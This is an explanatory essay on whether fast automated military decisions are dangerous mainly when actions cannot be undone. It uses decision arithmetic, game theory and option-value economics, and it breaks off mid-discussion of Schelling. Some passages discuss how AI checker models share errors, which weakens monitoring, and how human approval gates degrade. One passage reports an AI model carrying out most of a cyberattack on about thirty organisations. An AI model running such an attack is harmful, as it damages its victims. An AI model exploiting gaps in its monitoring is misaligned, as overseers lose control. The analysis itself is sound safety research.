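# Irreversible actions and the escalation risk of fast automated decisions

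## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The claim is that fast automated decisions in a conflict are dangerous mainly where nobody can undo a mistaken action. An air force can recall bombers it sent up on a false alarm, but not a ballistic missile it fired on one. Machines already make some military decisions faster than people can follow, and many strategists fear that such speed will turn mistakes into wars. If the claim is right, armed forces could let a system make routine, reversible decisions at machine speed and slow it down only for the irreversible ones.

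Bombers differ from missiles in speed as well as in whether they can be recalled. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer put Cold War flight times at several hours for bombers and cruise missiles, and at 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles. They say those delays gave people time to double-check false alarms. A missile's flight time is useful only to the side under attack, which can try to find out whether the warning is real, because the side that fired cannot recall the missile. A bomber's flight time is also useful to the side that sent it, which can still call it back. A US procedure of 1958 relied on this by having bombers turn back unless they received a further order.

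### Errors, tempo and the reversal window

An *error* is an action that the actor would not have taken had they known the facts, such as bombing a church in the belief that it is a radar station. The term does not cover a deliberate attack that later proves unwise.

*Decision tempo* is the number of decisions a system takes per unit of time. At a high enough tempo, errors that are rare per decision happen often. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that these made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements. But the error rate per possible encounter was tiny, because coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over a country with sixty batteries,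 and a Pentagon task force put the possible encounters in the millions. Scharre also describes a hypothetical weapon that mistakenly fires on friendly forces once in 10,000 encounters. It would look safe in a test report but could still cause hundreds of such incidents in a large campaign.

Most errors of this sort do no harm at first. A wrong label on a radar screen is harmless if someone corrects it before the battery fires. The *reversal window* is the time after an action during which someone can still undo it, and it can be very short. On 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E launched a remotely steered weapon at what they took to be a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's nose camera cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer steered it into an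 empty field. The tape later showed the outline of an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

The launch was an error, and the crew reversed it with three seconds to spare. If they had dropped an ordinary satellite-guided bomb, they could not have reversed the error after release. CNAS points out that a data link with an abort command would make this possible. The same mistake can therefore be reversible or irreversible depending on the equipment.

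### What counts as undoing

An action is *reversible* if someone can remove its effects before they cause lasting harm. It is *irreversible* if nobody can remove its effects by any means available in time. A *compensable* action falls between the two, because nobody can undo it exactly but someone can make up for its effects with a bounded, accepted loss.

A pricing incident on Amazon illustrates the first and third of these. In April 2011, the pricing algorithms of two sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Altmann and Sauer recount that one of the sellers eventually stepped in, and no damage followed because nobody had bought the book. This was exact restoration, because the price went back and nothing else had changed. If somebody had bought the book, the seller could have refunded the money and apologised, which would have been compensation.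 The word "accepted" matters because a state may pay the families of an aircrew it shot down by mistake, but hardly anyone would say that the payment makes up for the deaths.

Some effects also end by themselves, without repair. Jamming stops when the transmitter is switched off, and smoke drifts away. This makes such actions attractive, but whether they are safe still depends on timing. Losing radio for ten minutes matters little to a convoy on an empty road, but it may be fatal to an aircraft that a nearby air-defense battery has just mistaken for a missile.

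Reversibility therefore depends on who is in a position to undo an action, how fast they can do it, and what it would take, so it is not a fixed property of the action. Suppose an armed drone loses contact with its controllers. If it was built to be *fail-safe*, it does not carry out the dangerous action without an order, and the loss of contact is only a nuisance. A drone built to go on choosing targets alone, which CNAS calls "fail-deadly", leaves its controllers with the authority to recall it but no means of doing so. Speed also affects whether an action can be undone. Three seconds were just enough for the crew over Serbia. A system that makes a hundred decisions a second makes three hundred in that time, and if the later ones build on the first, cancelling the first no longer cancels the rest. For this reason, researchers who test software agents have tried to sort actions into formal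 classes.

Severity is different from irreversibility. A false evacuation order can empty a city for a week, shut its factories and frighten a million people, but everyone can go home afterwards. A warning shot into the sea is irreversible, though it hurts nobody. The two are not fully independent. If someone dies in the rush to leave the city, the order was not reversible, however quickly the mayor withdrew it, so calling an action reversible beforehand is a prediction about its effects.

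### Escalation and Kahn's ladder

*Escalation* is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. The best-known model of it is the *escalation ladder*, a list of possible moves, called rungs, ordered from mild to extreme. The American strategist Herman Kahn published the classic version, with 44 rungs, in *On Escalation* (1965). According to Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, Western defence experts have returned to ideas from that period to work out how the war in Ukraine might turn nuclear.

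Kahn thought a state could step onto the escalation ladder without having to climb it. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) stresses that he offered the ladder as an aid to understanding crises, not as a template for every one. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, he describes many paths between a low-level crisis and all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed". He saw escalation as a "competition in risk-taking" in which either side could usually win by doing more, if the other did not respond in kind.

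Kahn's ladder does not run from reversible moves at the bottom to irreversible ones at the top. The rungs below come from Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, which reproduces his descriptions. The last column applies the definitions above.

| Rung | Move | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Large conventional war | No |
| 15 | "Barely nuclear" war, with one or a few weapons used, perhaps by accident | No |
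| 17 | Evacuation of about 20 per cent of the population | Yes, people can return |
| 20 | "Peaceful" worldwide embargo or blockade | In part: governments can lift it, but lost trade needs compensation |
| 23 | Local nuclear war for military purposes | No |
| 24 | Provocative redeployments that make the opponent more vulnerable | Yes, if the forces go back |
| 29 | Exemplary attacks on population | No |
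| 30 | Evacuation of about 95 per cent of the population | Yes, at enormous cost |

Kahn's escalation ladder ranks moving troops higher than a local nuclear war, and evacuating one's own cities higher than an attack on the other side's people. This order makes sense if a move's rung depends on how close it brings the two sides to general war, including through what it leads the opponent to expect. An evacuation harms no enemy, but it suggests that the government expects to be bombed. Kahn called even a partial evacuation a momentous decision whose consequences nobody could reliably predict.

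He also thought that de-escalation differs from escalation, because one aggressive side is enough to cause a quarrel, whereas an agreement usually takes two. He warned that conventions seldom return once broken. After two or three uses of nuclear weapons, he thought, the custom of not using them would no longer be a strong barrier. Both remarks matter for the claim because a government can withdraw its own action alone but cannot reverse the resulting escalation by itself.

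### The flash war

The claim is meant to address Scharre's worry about a "flash war", in which opposing military systems interact so fast that the conflict escalates before people can intervene. Scharre's model for this is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped cut US share prices by almost a tenth in minutes.

The argument begins with competition. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes "an arms race in speed", in which each country reduces the human role in its decisions so that it can act before its rivals. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he cited Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who asked how the United States would respond if competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. A military might feel it has to keep up even if it distrusts its own software.

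Rivals do not show each other their code, so nobody has been able to test beforehand how their systems will interact when they meet. Altmann and Sauer sketch how such an encounter might go. In a severe crisis, two swarms of armed drones operate close together, with software that has to react within a split second or risk losing the drones. One swarm's sensors register a glint of sunlight. Its software classes the glint as a rocket flame and counter-attacks, and the other side then responds to a real attack.

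Stock exchanges survive such incidents because they have circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too quickly. More than 1,200 of them tripped on one day in 2015. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) that battlefields have no such device, and no outside authority can pause the fighting. He argues that even if people regained control, an incident that had killed troops could anger the public so much that leaders would find it hard to back down.

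The claim concerns this last step. If the two swarms could only manoeuvre and jam, the same glint would set off the same chain of reactions just as fast, but the officers who took back control would find both swarms intact and nobody dead. Scharre does not separate reversible from irreversible actions in this way. He told 80,000 Hours that a speed limit on warfare is an appealing idea, but that he does not know how to put it into practice. A limit on irreversible actions alone would be a much smaller request.

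*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, jokes that war at machine speed is always ten years away. It traces the fear of automated escalation to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence project of the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of the project's panels, arguing that nobody could test such software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. His argument is a reason both to doubt that militaries can build such systems and to expect errors if they do.

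Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, cites a computer network intrusion disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI model carried out most of an attack on roughly thirty organisations and people made only a handful of the decisions. On nuclear weapons, however, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* finds too little evidence for an empirical assessment. It also argues that states which trust their ability to strike back after an attack have less reason to take dangerous risks with automation. A government with a missile half an hour away gains little from deciding in a millisecond. Flash wars are most plausible at short range and in cyberspace, where the pace depends on how fast decisions are made rather than on flight times.

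### A strong and a weak form

The claim has a strong form, that speed is harmless if someone can undo every action, and a weak form, that irreversible actions account for most of the risk that speed adds. A single war that grew out of a fast chain of reversible steps would refute the strong form but not the weak one. If a faster system raised the yearly chance of war from two per cent to three (the numbers are invented), the weak form would predict that slowing only the irreversible actions to their old speed would remove more than half of that increase.

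If "reversible" means that someone removes an action's effects before they do lasting harm, then reversible actions cannot cause lasting harm, and the strong form of the claim is true by definition. For the claim to be informative, we must judge whether each action is reversible in advance and by its direct effects. By that standard, a drone flight is reversible if the drone can fly back, and deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup. It is then an open question whether reversible actions can cause lasting harm in some other way.

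Oktenli's article makes a current military version of the claim. He would let a system act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible, such as collecting more sensor data or repositioning. A strike that risks irreversible harm would have to pass a *gate*, a rule or device that stops an action until some condition is met. Here the condition is a person's approval. He does not want to slow the whole system to human speed, because that would give the advantage to an opponent who stays fast.

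Repositioning is an awkward example because it can be reversed but may still provoke the other side, which is one objection to the claim. A drone that moves ten kilometres forward can move back, but the other side may have fired by then. Altmann and Sauer list sudden and unexpected moves by the adversary among the false signs of attack that could set off the swarms they describe. Rung 24 of Kahn's escalation ladder consists of redeployments.

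Small reversible harms may also add up, as a hundred brief power cuts do, or harmless steps may combine into one harmful act, as scanning a network and collecting its passwords combine into a break-in. Oktenli himself, describing an agent that strings together hundreds of small decisions a minute, warns that "innocuous steps assemble into decisive harm" and that a control which checks each step separately cannot detect the sequence. A faster tempo makes both problems worse because it leaves less time for anyone to notice the pattern.

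The remaining objection is that an opponent may exploit the pause. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that a rival who removes the human gate altogether cycles at machine speed, while the side that keeps it cycles only as fast as its slowest officer. The article limits this point to situations where the difference in speed between attack and defence decides the outcome. The benefit of a pause may also be too small to justify the delay. Contributors to War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, expect people in machine-speed systems to become bottlenecks and to cope by approving decisions in batches. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* calls late human overrides least trustworthy in combat, where time is short and decisions are often irreversible. The battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 required an operator to approve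 the shot, and the operator approved it.

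## The arithmetic of fast decisions when errors can and cannot be undone

A simple game shows why it could matter so much whether anyone can undo an error. In each round, two players both mean to keep the peace, but each has a chance of attacking by mistake, set here at 0.001 for illustration.

Suppose neither player ever forgives, so the first attack starts a permanent conflict. If each player has a 0.1% chance of erring in a given round, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.999², or almost exactly 0.002, so peace lasts 500 rounds on average. With the same error rate per round, that is 500 days at one round a day, but a little over 8 minutes at one round a second.

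Now suppose the players do forgive, and each conflict ends after 3 rounds on average. They spend 3 rounds out of every 503 in conflict, or about 0.6 per cent, at either tempo. A faster tempo makes their conflicts shorter and more frequent. At one round a day, they have a three-day conflict about every 17 months. At one round a second, they have about 172 three-second conflicts a day, which add up to less than nine minutes.

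### Forgiving and unforgiving strategies

Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) analysed a fuller version of this game in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players take turns either cooperating, which lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, or refusing. On each turn, there is a 5 per cent chance that a player does the opposite of what they intended. The researchers calculated the results for 26 simple strategies over 100 rounds. A player using "Grim" cooperates until the opponent first refuses, then never intentionally cooperates again. A player using "Forgiver" answers a refusal by refusing once, then offers cooperation again whatever the opponent has done in the meantime.

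If one of two Forgivers refuses by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and then both go back to cooperating. Without mistakes, each player would earn 200 over the game.

| Strategy of both players | After one mistaken refusal | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Nothing changes | 190.0 |
| Forgiver | Both recover in three rounds | 174.8 |
| Tit-for-tat (copy the opponent's last move) | Both keep refusing until another mistake | 104.5 |
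| Grim | Both refuse for good | 28.1 |

Two Grims do so badly because, at this error rate, the first mistake comes after about ten rounds. The result for tit-for-tat is more surprising, since each player will cooperate as soon as the other does. But neither will go first, so they stay in conflict until one cooperates by accident.

Forgiveness can also be exploited. Against an opponent who always refuses, a Forgiver loses 36.1 over the game while the opponent gains 148.4. Zagorsky and colleagues show that permanent refusers cannot spread in a population of Forgivers if the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost, which at a 5 per cent error rate means about 2.3 times the cost. They also let populations evolve from 10,000 random starting mixtures. When the benefit was three times the cost, 77 per cent ended up in a cooperative mixture led by Forgiver. When it was twice the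 cost, only 33 per cent did, and 52 per cent ended up with Grim. Whether forgiveness is a good policy therefore depends on how much peace is worth to both sides. These calculations apply to players who follow fixed rules, and experiments are needed to show how people play when mistakes occur.

### Absorbing states

In the game without forgiveness, conflict is an *absorbing state*, which the players can enter but never leave. The chance that they are still at peace after n rounds is about 0.998ⁿ, or 37 per cent after 500 rounds and 5 per cent after 1,500. After an hour at one round a second (3,600 rounds), it is less than one in a thousand.

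If the players can reach an absorbing state from wherever they are, and the chance of entering it does not shrink towards zero, they will eventually end up in it. Making fewer mistakes only delays this. Tempo determines how many rounds they play in the period that matters. A government that expects to face a rival for thirty years must survive about 11,000 rounds at one a day, and almost a billion at one a second.

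An absorbing state can also be a good one. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) calls a strategy generous if a player using it sometimes cooperates after being exploited, and also after both players have refused to cooperate. When two players use suitable generous strategies, mutual cooperation is the only absorbing state. A mistake interrupts their cooperation, but they eventually return to it. One can compute how many rounds this takes on average, and they return sooner if they play those rounds faster.

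### Errors and repairs

The general form of the argument needs only two quantities. Let *a* be the rate at which errors occur while all is well, and *m* the rate at which someone repairs them. In the long run, a system has to enter the error state as often as it leaves it. If *x* is the share of time it spends in error, then a(1 − x) = mx, which gives

x = a / (a + m).

Reliability engineers use the same formula for the share of time that a machine is out of service.

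Suppose the error rate *a* is 1 an hour and the repair rate *m* is 99 an hour, so an average repair takes about 36 seconds. The system is then in error 1 per cent of the time. Raising both rates tenfold leaves that share unchanged, but raising only the error rate tenfold increases it to 9.2 per cent. For the unforgiving players, *m* is zero, so in the long run they are in error 100 per cent of the time, however small *a* is.

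The claim therefore depends on repairs keeping up with errors. For the forgiving players they did so automatically, because each conflict lasted a certain number of rounds and ended sooner when the rounds were faster. Real repairs often do not speed up along with decisions. A commander who buys software that launches ten times as many drones will not notice a mistaken launch ten times as quickly, or get through to the other side's headquarters in a tenth of the time. Repairs can keep pace when software does them too, as when a program restores a deleted file from a backup. A repair that needs the opponent's agreement can go no faster than the slower of the two governments.

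Faster decisions can also raise the number of errors per decision. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when two partners can change their actions more often. When each partner sees exactly what the other does, this has the same effect as a lower interest rate, which makes future gains count for more. This equivalence fails when they see each other's actions imperfectly. An officer who watches a foreign ship for a day before reacting has much more evidence than a program that reacts after a second of radar data. If the program mistakes a larger share of innocent moves for hostile ones, *a* rises by more than the tempo does.

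The formula also underestimates the harm from a system that keeps making errors while someone is repairing the last one. Suppose one team repairs errors one at a time, at up to 99 an hour. If errors arrive faster than that, the backlog grows without limit, and the average repair time for a single error is no longer a useful guide to how long errors last.

### The chance of catching an error in time

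A repair is worthless if it comes after the harm. Suppose that people have the same chance of catching an error in every minute, at a rate *m*, and that they have a reversal window of length *T*. The chance that they do not catch it in time is

exp(−mT),

where exp(−mT) means the number 2.718… raised to the power −mT. If it takes ten minutes on average to detect an error, they miss 5 per cent of errors when the window is 30 minutes and 61 per cent when it is 5 minutes.

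The relevant quantity is the product mT, the length of the window divided by the average detection time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, uses a similar ratio to decide how far to automate an action, dividing the time available for the decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the ratio is below one, nobody can approve each action separately. The ratio is one of the paper's five criteria, of which reversibility is the most important because it "converts an error into a cost".

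An opponent can shorten *T* by reacting faster. A program might send an unarmed drone over a border by mistake, and its owners might need ten minutes on average to notice. If the other side takes half an hour to decide to shoot, the owners will probably have turned the drone round in time. If the other side automates its air defence and shoots after five minutes, they probably won't. The faster response makes the same mistake much harder to reverse, and can make it irreversible.

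The result also depends on how predictable the opponent's response time is. If it varies randomly around an average of 30 minutes, in the same way as the detection time, the chance that the opponent responds first is 25 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the opponent always takes 30 minutes. The chance is higher because the opponent will sometimes shoot after only two or three minutes.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) applies this formula to false warnings of missile attack. This case differs slightly from the drone example because people have to catch a false alarm before a leader launches missiles in response. The paper assumes that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows the exponential pattern above. The leader has to decide before the apparent attack arrives and disrupts the chain of command.

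The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to that paper gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely value for the average resolution time, within a range of 1 to 6 minutes. It also lists decision times for leaders who are prepared to launch on evidence from a single type of sensor, which is the model's assumption about leaders in a crisis. The last column below applies the formula to the most likely values.

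| Who receives the warning | Apparent attack | Decision time | Chance the alarm is still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land-based long-range missile | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% |
| Russia | Land-based long-range missile | 16 minutes | 1% |
| United States | Missile from a submarine | 3.25 minutes | 40% |
| Russia | Missile from a submarine | Practically none | Almost 100% |

Between 1977 and 1983, the United States had from 43 to 255 minor alarms a year. The midpoint, 149, is equivalent to about 12 in a 30-day crisis. If all 12 appeared to be land-based missiles, about 0.04 would be expected to remain unresolved at the deadline, compared with almost 5 if all 12 appeared to come from submarines.

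In a model by Barrett and colleagues, keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts lowered the median estimate of the yearly probability that either country launches in response to a false alarm from 0.009 to 0.003. If only one country moved its submarines, the estimate fell to 0.005. Barrett and colleagues kept the number of alarms and the time needed to resolve them the same, so the reduction came entirely from having more time to decide.

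The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Without any change in submarine patrols, the 90 per cent range for the yearly probability ran from 0.0002 to 0.07. The researchers found no historical case from which to estimate how often leaders would launch on a serious false alarm in a crisis, so they treated every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They took several inputs from an older model in *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986). *Accidental Nuclear War* concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises if both sides were ready to launch on warning.

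Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that they had little data to support the exponential pattern. The pattern makes long windows look very safe because it implies that someone eventually catches every error. Suppose instead that one error in ten is never noticed, and that the other nine follow the pattern with an average of ten minutes. A 30-minute window would then miss about 14 per cent of errors rather than 5 per cent, and even a one-year window would miss 10 per cent.

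### The number of decisions

Some actions have no reversal window, and for these only the number of errors matters. A system that makes 100,000 decisions a day and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong makes ten errors a day. If 1 per cent of its actions are irreversible, and these are wrong as often as the others, it makes one irreversible error every ten days.

Suppose its makers then increase the tempo a hundredfold and cut the error rate to a tenth. The new version is ten times as accurate, but it makes 10 million decisions and 100 errors a day, and one of those errors is irreversible. To keep the old daily rate of irreversible errors, they would have to cut the error rate by the same factor as they increased the tempo.

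Shu and Wei (2026) express this as a probability in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*. If each of N actions has an independent chance p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the first version of the system above, p is one in a million, so the chance of an irreversible error is about 10 per cent on any one day, 63 per cent over ten days and 95 per cent over thirty. Their result that the risk rises with the number of actions requires p to stay above some minimum as N grows. If p fell as fast as N rose, the risk would stay the same.

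Suppose, with the same numbers, that a gate limits the fast system to the slow system's 1,000 irreversible actions a day, and only reversible decisions run at the higher tempo. With its better error rate, the fast system would make one irreversible error every 100 days instead of one a day. It would also make about 99 reversible errors a day, which people or machines would have to repair. This is the trade-off in the claim, and it is a good one if the commanders do not need more irreversible actions than before and the repairs keep up.

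One per cent is close to the rate that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found in ordinary commercial use. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers almost a million tool calls, which are single commands that an AI agent gives to other software. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

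The figure is a weak guide to other settings. Claude classified each call separately, so the figure does not account for reversible calls that together added up to something irreversible. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, where programmers keep old versions of their work. Some of the alarming calls were probably tests rather than real actions. There is no reason to expect a similar share of irreversible actions in a military system, and for a missile battery the share would be far higher.

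### Correlated errors

The calculations above treat errors as independent, like separate throws of dice. This matters most when a second system checks the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two AI models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

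p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent are both wrong 0.5 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. If the weaker model makes every error that the better one makes, the figure is 5 per cent. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average measured between models' written answers, it is 2.1 per cent, about four times the independent figure.

The slow system in the volume example could have a checker that wrongly approves one bad action in twenty. If the checker's errors are independent of the first system's, irreversible errors fall from one every ten days to one every 200 days. If the checker misses the same bad actions as the first system, the rate does not fall at all.

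Buying the checker from a different company helps less than one would expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models. With one way of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another, shared errors rose slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so using better models does not solve the problem either. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

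With more than two checkers, even careful measurements of how often each pair fails together would underestimate how often all of them fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 per cent), about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. The exact multiple is uncertain because it rests on only those 17 problems.

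These studies concern questions with known answers, not decisions about weapons. Military errors may be even more strongly correlated, because the same event can cause many of them at once. An average of ten errors a day could mean ten every day, or none for a year and then 3,650 in one afternoon when enemy jamming confuses the drones. The jamming would also slow repairs by cutting off the people trying to recall the drones.

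Early-warning systems had a version of this problem. Barrett and colleagues recount that the US warning command in effect gave political tension the same weight as its satellites and its radars, and that signs from any two of the three were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In calm times, a false alarm at that level required two independent errors, but in a crisis tension already counted as one of the two signs, so a single faulty sensor was enough.

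### Small harms and uneven error rates

The formula a/(a + m) gives the share of time spent in error, so 172 three-second conflicts count the same as one that lasts almost nine minutes. Whether they are equally bad depends on what else a conflict can set off. Suppose each conflict between the forgiving players has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning into a war that never ends. On average, such a war would start after almost 14,000 years at one round a day, but after only 58 days at one round a second.

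This small change brings back the absorbing state, and with it the danger of a fast tempo. The strong form of the claim then fails, unless the danger grows with the time spent in conflict rather than with the number of conflicts. In that case, a three-second conflict would be far less likely to turn into a war than a three-day one, and tempo would again make no difference. That is plausible for public anger, which takes time to build. It is much less plausible for software, because each new incident is another chance for the software to misread what is happening.

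The volume example also assumes that irreversible actions are wrong as often as reversible ones. People usually take more care over what they cannot undo. If this made such errors ten times rarer, the slow system would make one every 100 days rather than every ten. But there are also reasons to expect more errors. Irreversible military actions are rare, so system designers have few real cases to learn from, and such actions tend to come up in confused situations when time is short. If they were wrong ten times as often as routine decisions, the slow system would make one irreversible error a day.

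Opponents can also affect the error rate. A rival who wants a pretext may try to provoke a mistaken shot, and one who knows that a system always forgives may disguise an attack as an accident. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that one might regard a departure from cooperation as a ploy rather than an error. In that case *a* depends partly on what the other side stands to gain, so engineers cannot measure it before a war as a property of the machine.

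## When it pays to wait, to commit or to strike first

An action that nobody can undo should need stronger evidence than one that somebody can, and simple arithmetic shows how much stronger. Suppose a commander receives a warning of a missile attack. If the attack is real, launching missiles in return saves 20 units of damage, perhaps by destroying weapons that the enemy has not yet fired. If the warning is false, launching starts a war and costs 100. (The numbers are only for illustration.) If p is the probability that the attack is real, launching is better than doing nothing when

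20p > 100(1 − p),

so the commander needs to be more than 83 per cent confident. Sending up bombers saves only 10 units if the attack is real, but a false alarm costs only 1, because the commander can recall them. Then 10p has to exceed 1 − p, and 9 per cent confidence is enough.

The commander should send the bombers and hold back the missiles at any confidence between 9 and 83 per cent. The thresholds differ because launching the missiles by mistake causes a greater loss than sending the bombers by mistake. If the missiles had a reliable abort command, a false launch would also cause a loss of only 1, and the commander would need less than 5 per cent confidence to launch them.

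These figures compare acting with doing nothing. Often the commander can also wait a few minutes and find out whether the attack is real.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have worked out the value of waiting before making irreversible decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it permanently. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, planners can wait and build later, when they know more, but they cannot restore what building destroys. Henry proved that planners who treat uncertain benefits as if they were sure to equal their average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

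Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the idea in a model with two periods. In each period the decision *x* is either 0 (hold back) or 1 (act). Someone who acts in the first period has also fixed the second, because x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. Between the two periods, the decision-maker learns an unknown fact θ, such as whether the attack is real. If *u* is the payoff and E stands for the average over the possible facts, the *quasi-option value* is

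E[max u(0, x₂, θ)] − max E[u(0, x₂, θ)],

where "max" means choosing the better x₂. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the fact and then chooses. In the second, they have to choose on averages. The difference is what learning is worth to someone who has held back, and it is never negative.

In the missile warning example, suppose the commander is 90 per cent confident that the attack is real, above the 83 per cent threshold. Waiting will reveal whether it is real, but if it is, there is a one in three chance that it destroys the missiles first.

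| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Never launch | 0 |
| Launch now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 0.6 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 2 |
| Wait, learn the truth, launch only if the attack is real | 0.6 × 20 = 12 |

The commander should wait, despite being confident enough to launch and despite the risk to the missiles. The quasi-option value is 12 − 2 = 10, which equals the expected loss from launching on a false alarm. Under Traeger's decision rule, acting at once has to gain more than the quasi-option value plus the "simple option value", which is the gain from being able to act later without having learned anything. Launching at once gains only 8, which is less than 10 + 2 = 12.

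Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who study business investment, define the value of an option differently. They subtract the best result for someone who must act now or never (8) from the best result for someone who may wait (12), which gives 4. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two concepts are equivalent. Traeger shows that the two values can coincide, but that the quasi-option value measures the benefit of learning for someone who waits, while the Dixit-Pindyck value measures the net benefit of being allowed to wait.

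The distinction matters because a positive quasi-option value is not in itself a reason to wait. If a real attack had a 60 per cent chance of destroying the missiles first, waiting would be worth 7.2 and launching at once would be worth 8, so the commander should launch. The quasi-option value would still be 7.2, but the Dixit-Pindyck value would be zero. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found this confusion in another economist's work. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's reminder that an irreversible action may still be the right one.

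The confidence the commander needs therefore depends on what waiting puts at risk. Let *w* be the chance that a real attack removes the option before the commander knows the attack is real. Launching missiles now is better than waiting if 20pw > 100(1 − p), and sending bombers now is better than waiting if 10pw > 1 − p.

| Chance of losing the option by waiting (w) | Confidence needed to launch missiles now | Confidence needed to send bombers now |
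|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 9% |
| 50% | 91% | 17% |
| 10% | 98% | 50% |
| 0% | Never worth it before the truth is known | Never worth it before the truth is known |

When w is 100 per cent, waiting is no better than doing nothing, and the table gives the original thresholds. A commander whose forces are vulnerable has reason to act on weaker evidence, which is the logic behind launching on warning.

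The examples so far have assumed that waiting reveals the whole truth. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce the uncertainty. In the example with a one in three risk to the missiles, waiting beats launching only if it exposes more than 60 per cent of false alarms in time. Barrett and colleagues estimate that 40 per cent of false alarms would remain unresolved when an American leader faces what looks like a missile from a submarine, so waiting and launching would be almost equally good. If it looked like a land-based missile, waiting would be much better.

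Waiting can also do irreversible harm. In the OECD chapter's example, governments that delay climate policy avoid spending money they could never recover, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime. The commander has the same problem, because a missile can't be recalled once launched, but the enemy may destroy it if he waits. Slowing down every irreversible action makes sense only if waiting by mistake is less dangerous than acting by mistake, which may not be true when the commander's forces are vulnerable to attack.

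Sometimes acting is the only way to get the information. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of drilling an exploratory well to find out whether there is oil, and they agree that this strengthens the case for some development. In a crisis, a reconnaissance flight over a suspected launch site might serve the same purpose. Such a flight is a good use of a fast system if the other side does not mistake it for the start of an attack.

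All these results depend heavily on the payoffs. If the loss from a false launch were 1,000 rather than 100, the original threshold would rise from 83 to 98 per cent. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than what the forests were worth. If a military's planners disagree about how bad an accidental war would be, a better estimate of the value of waiting will not settle their launch rules.

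### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The other side may still be deciding whether to attack, and its decision may depend on what it expects the commander to do. The commander's calculation leaves this out because it treats the chance of an attack as fixed.

The American economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to shoot in self-defence. If the householder waits to find out what the burglar wants, he may be shot before he can act.

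In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides' fears of surprise attack could build on each other even if both sides were rational. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (reprinted as Schelling, 1980), each side scores 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has a known probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake.

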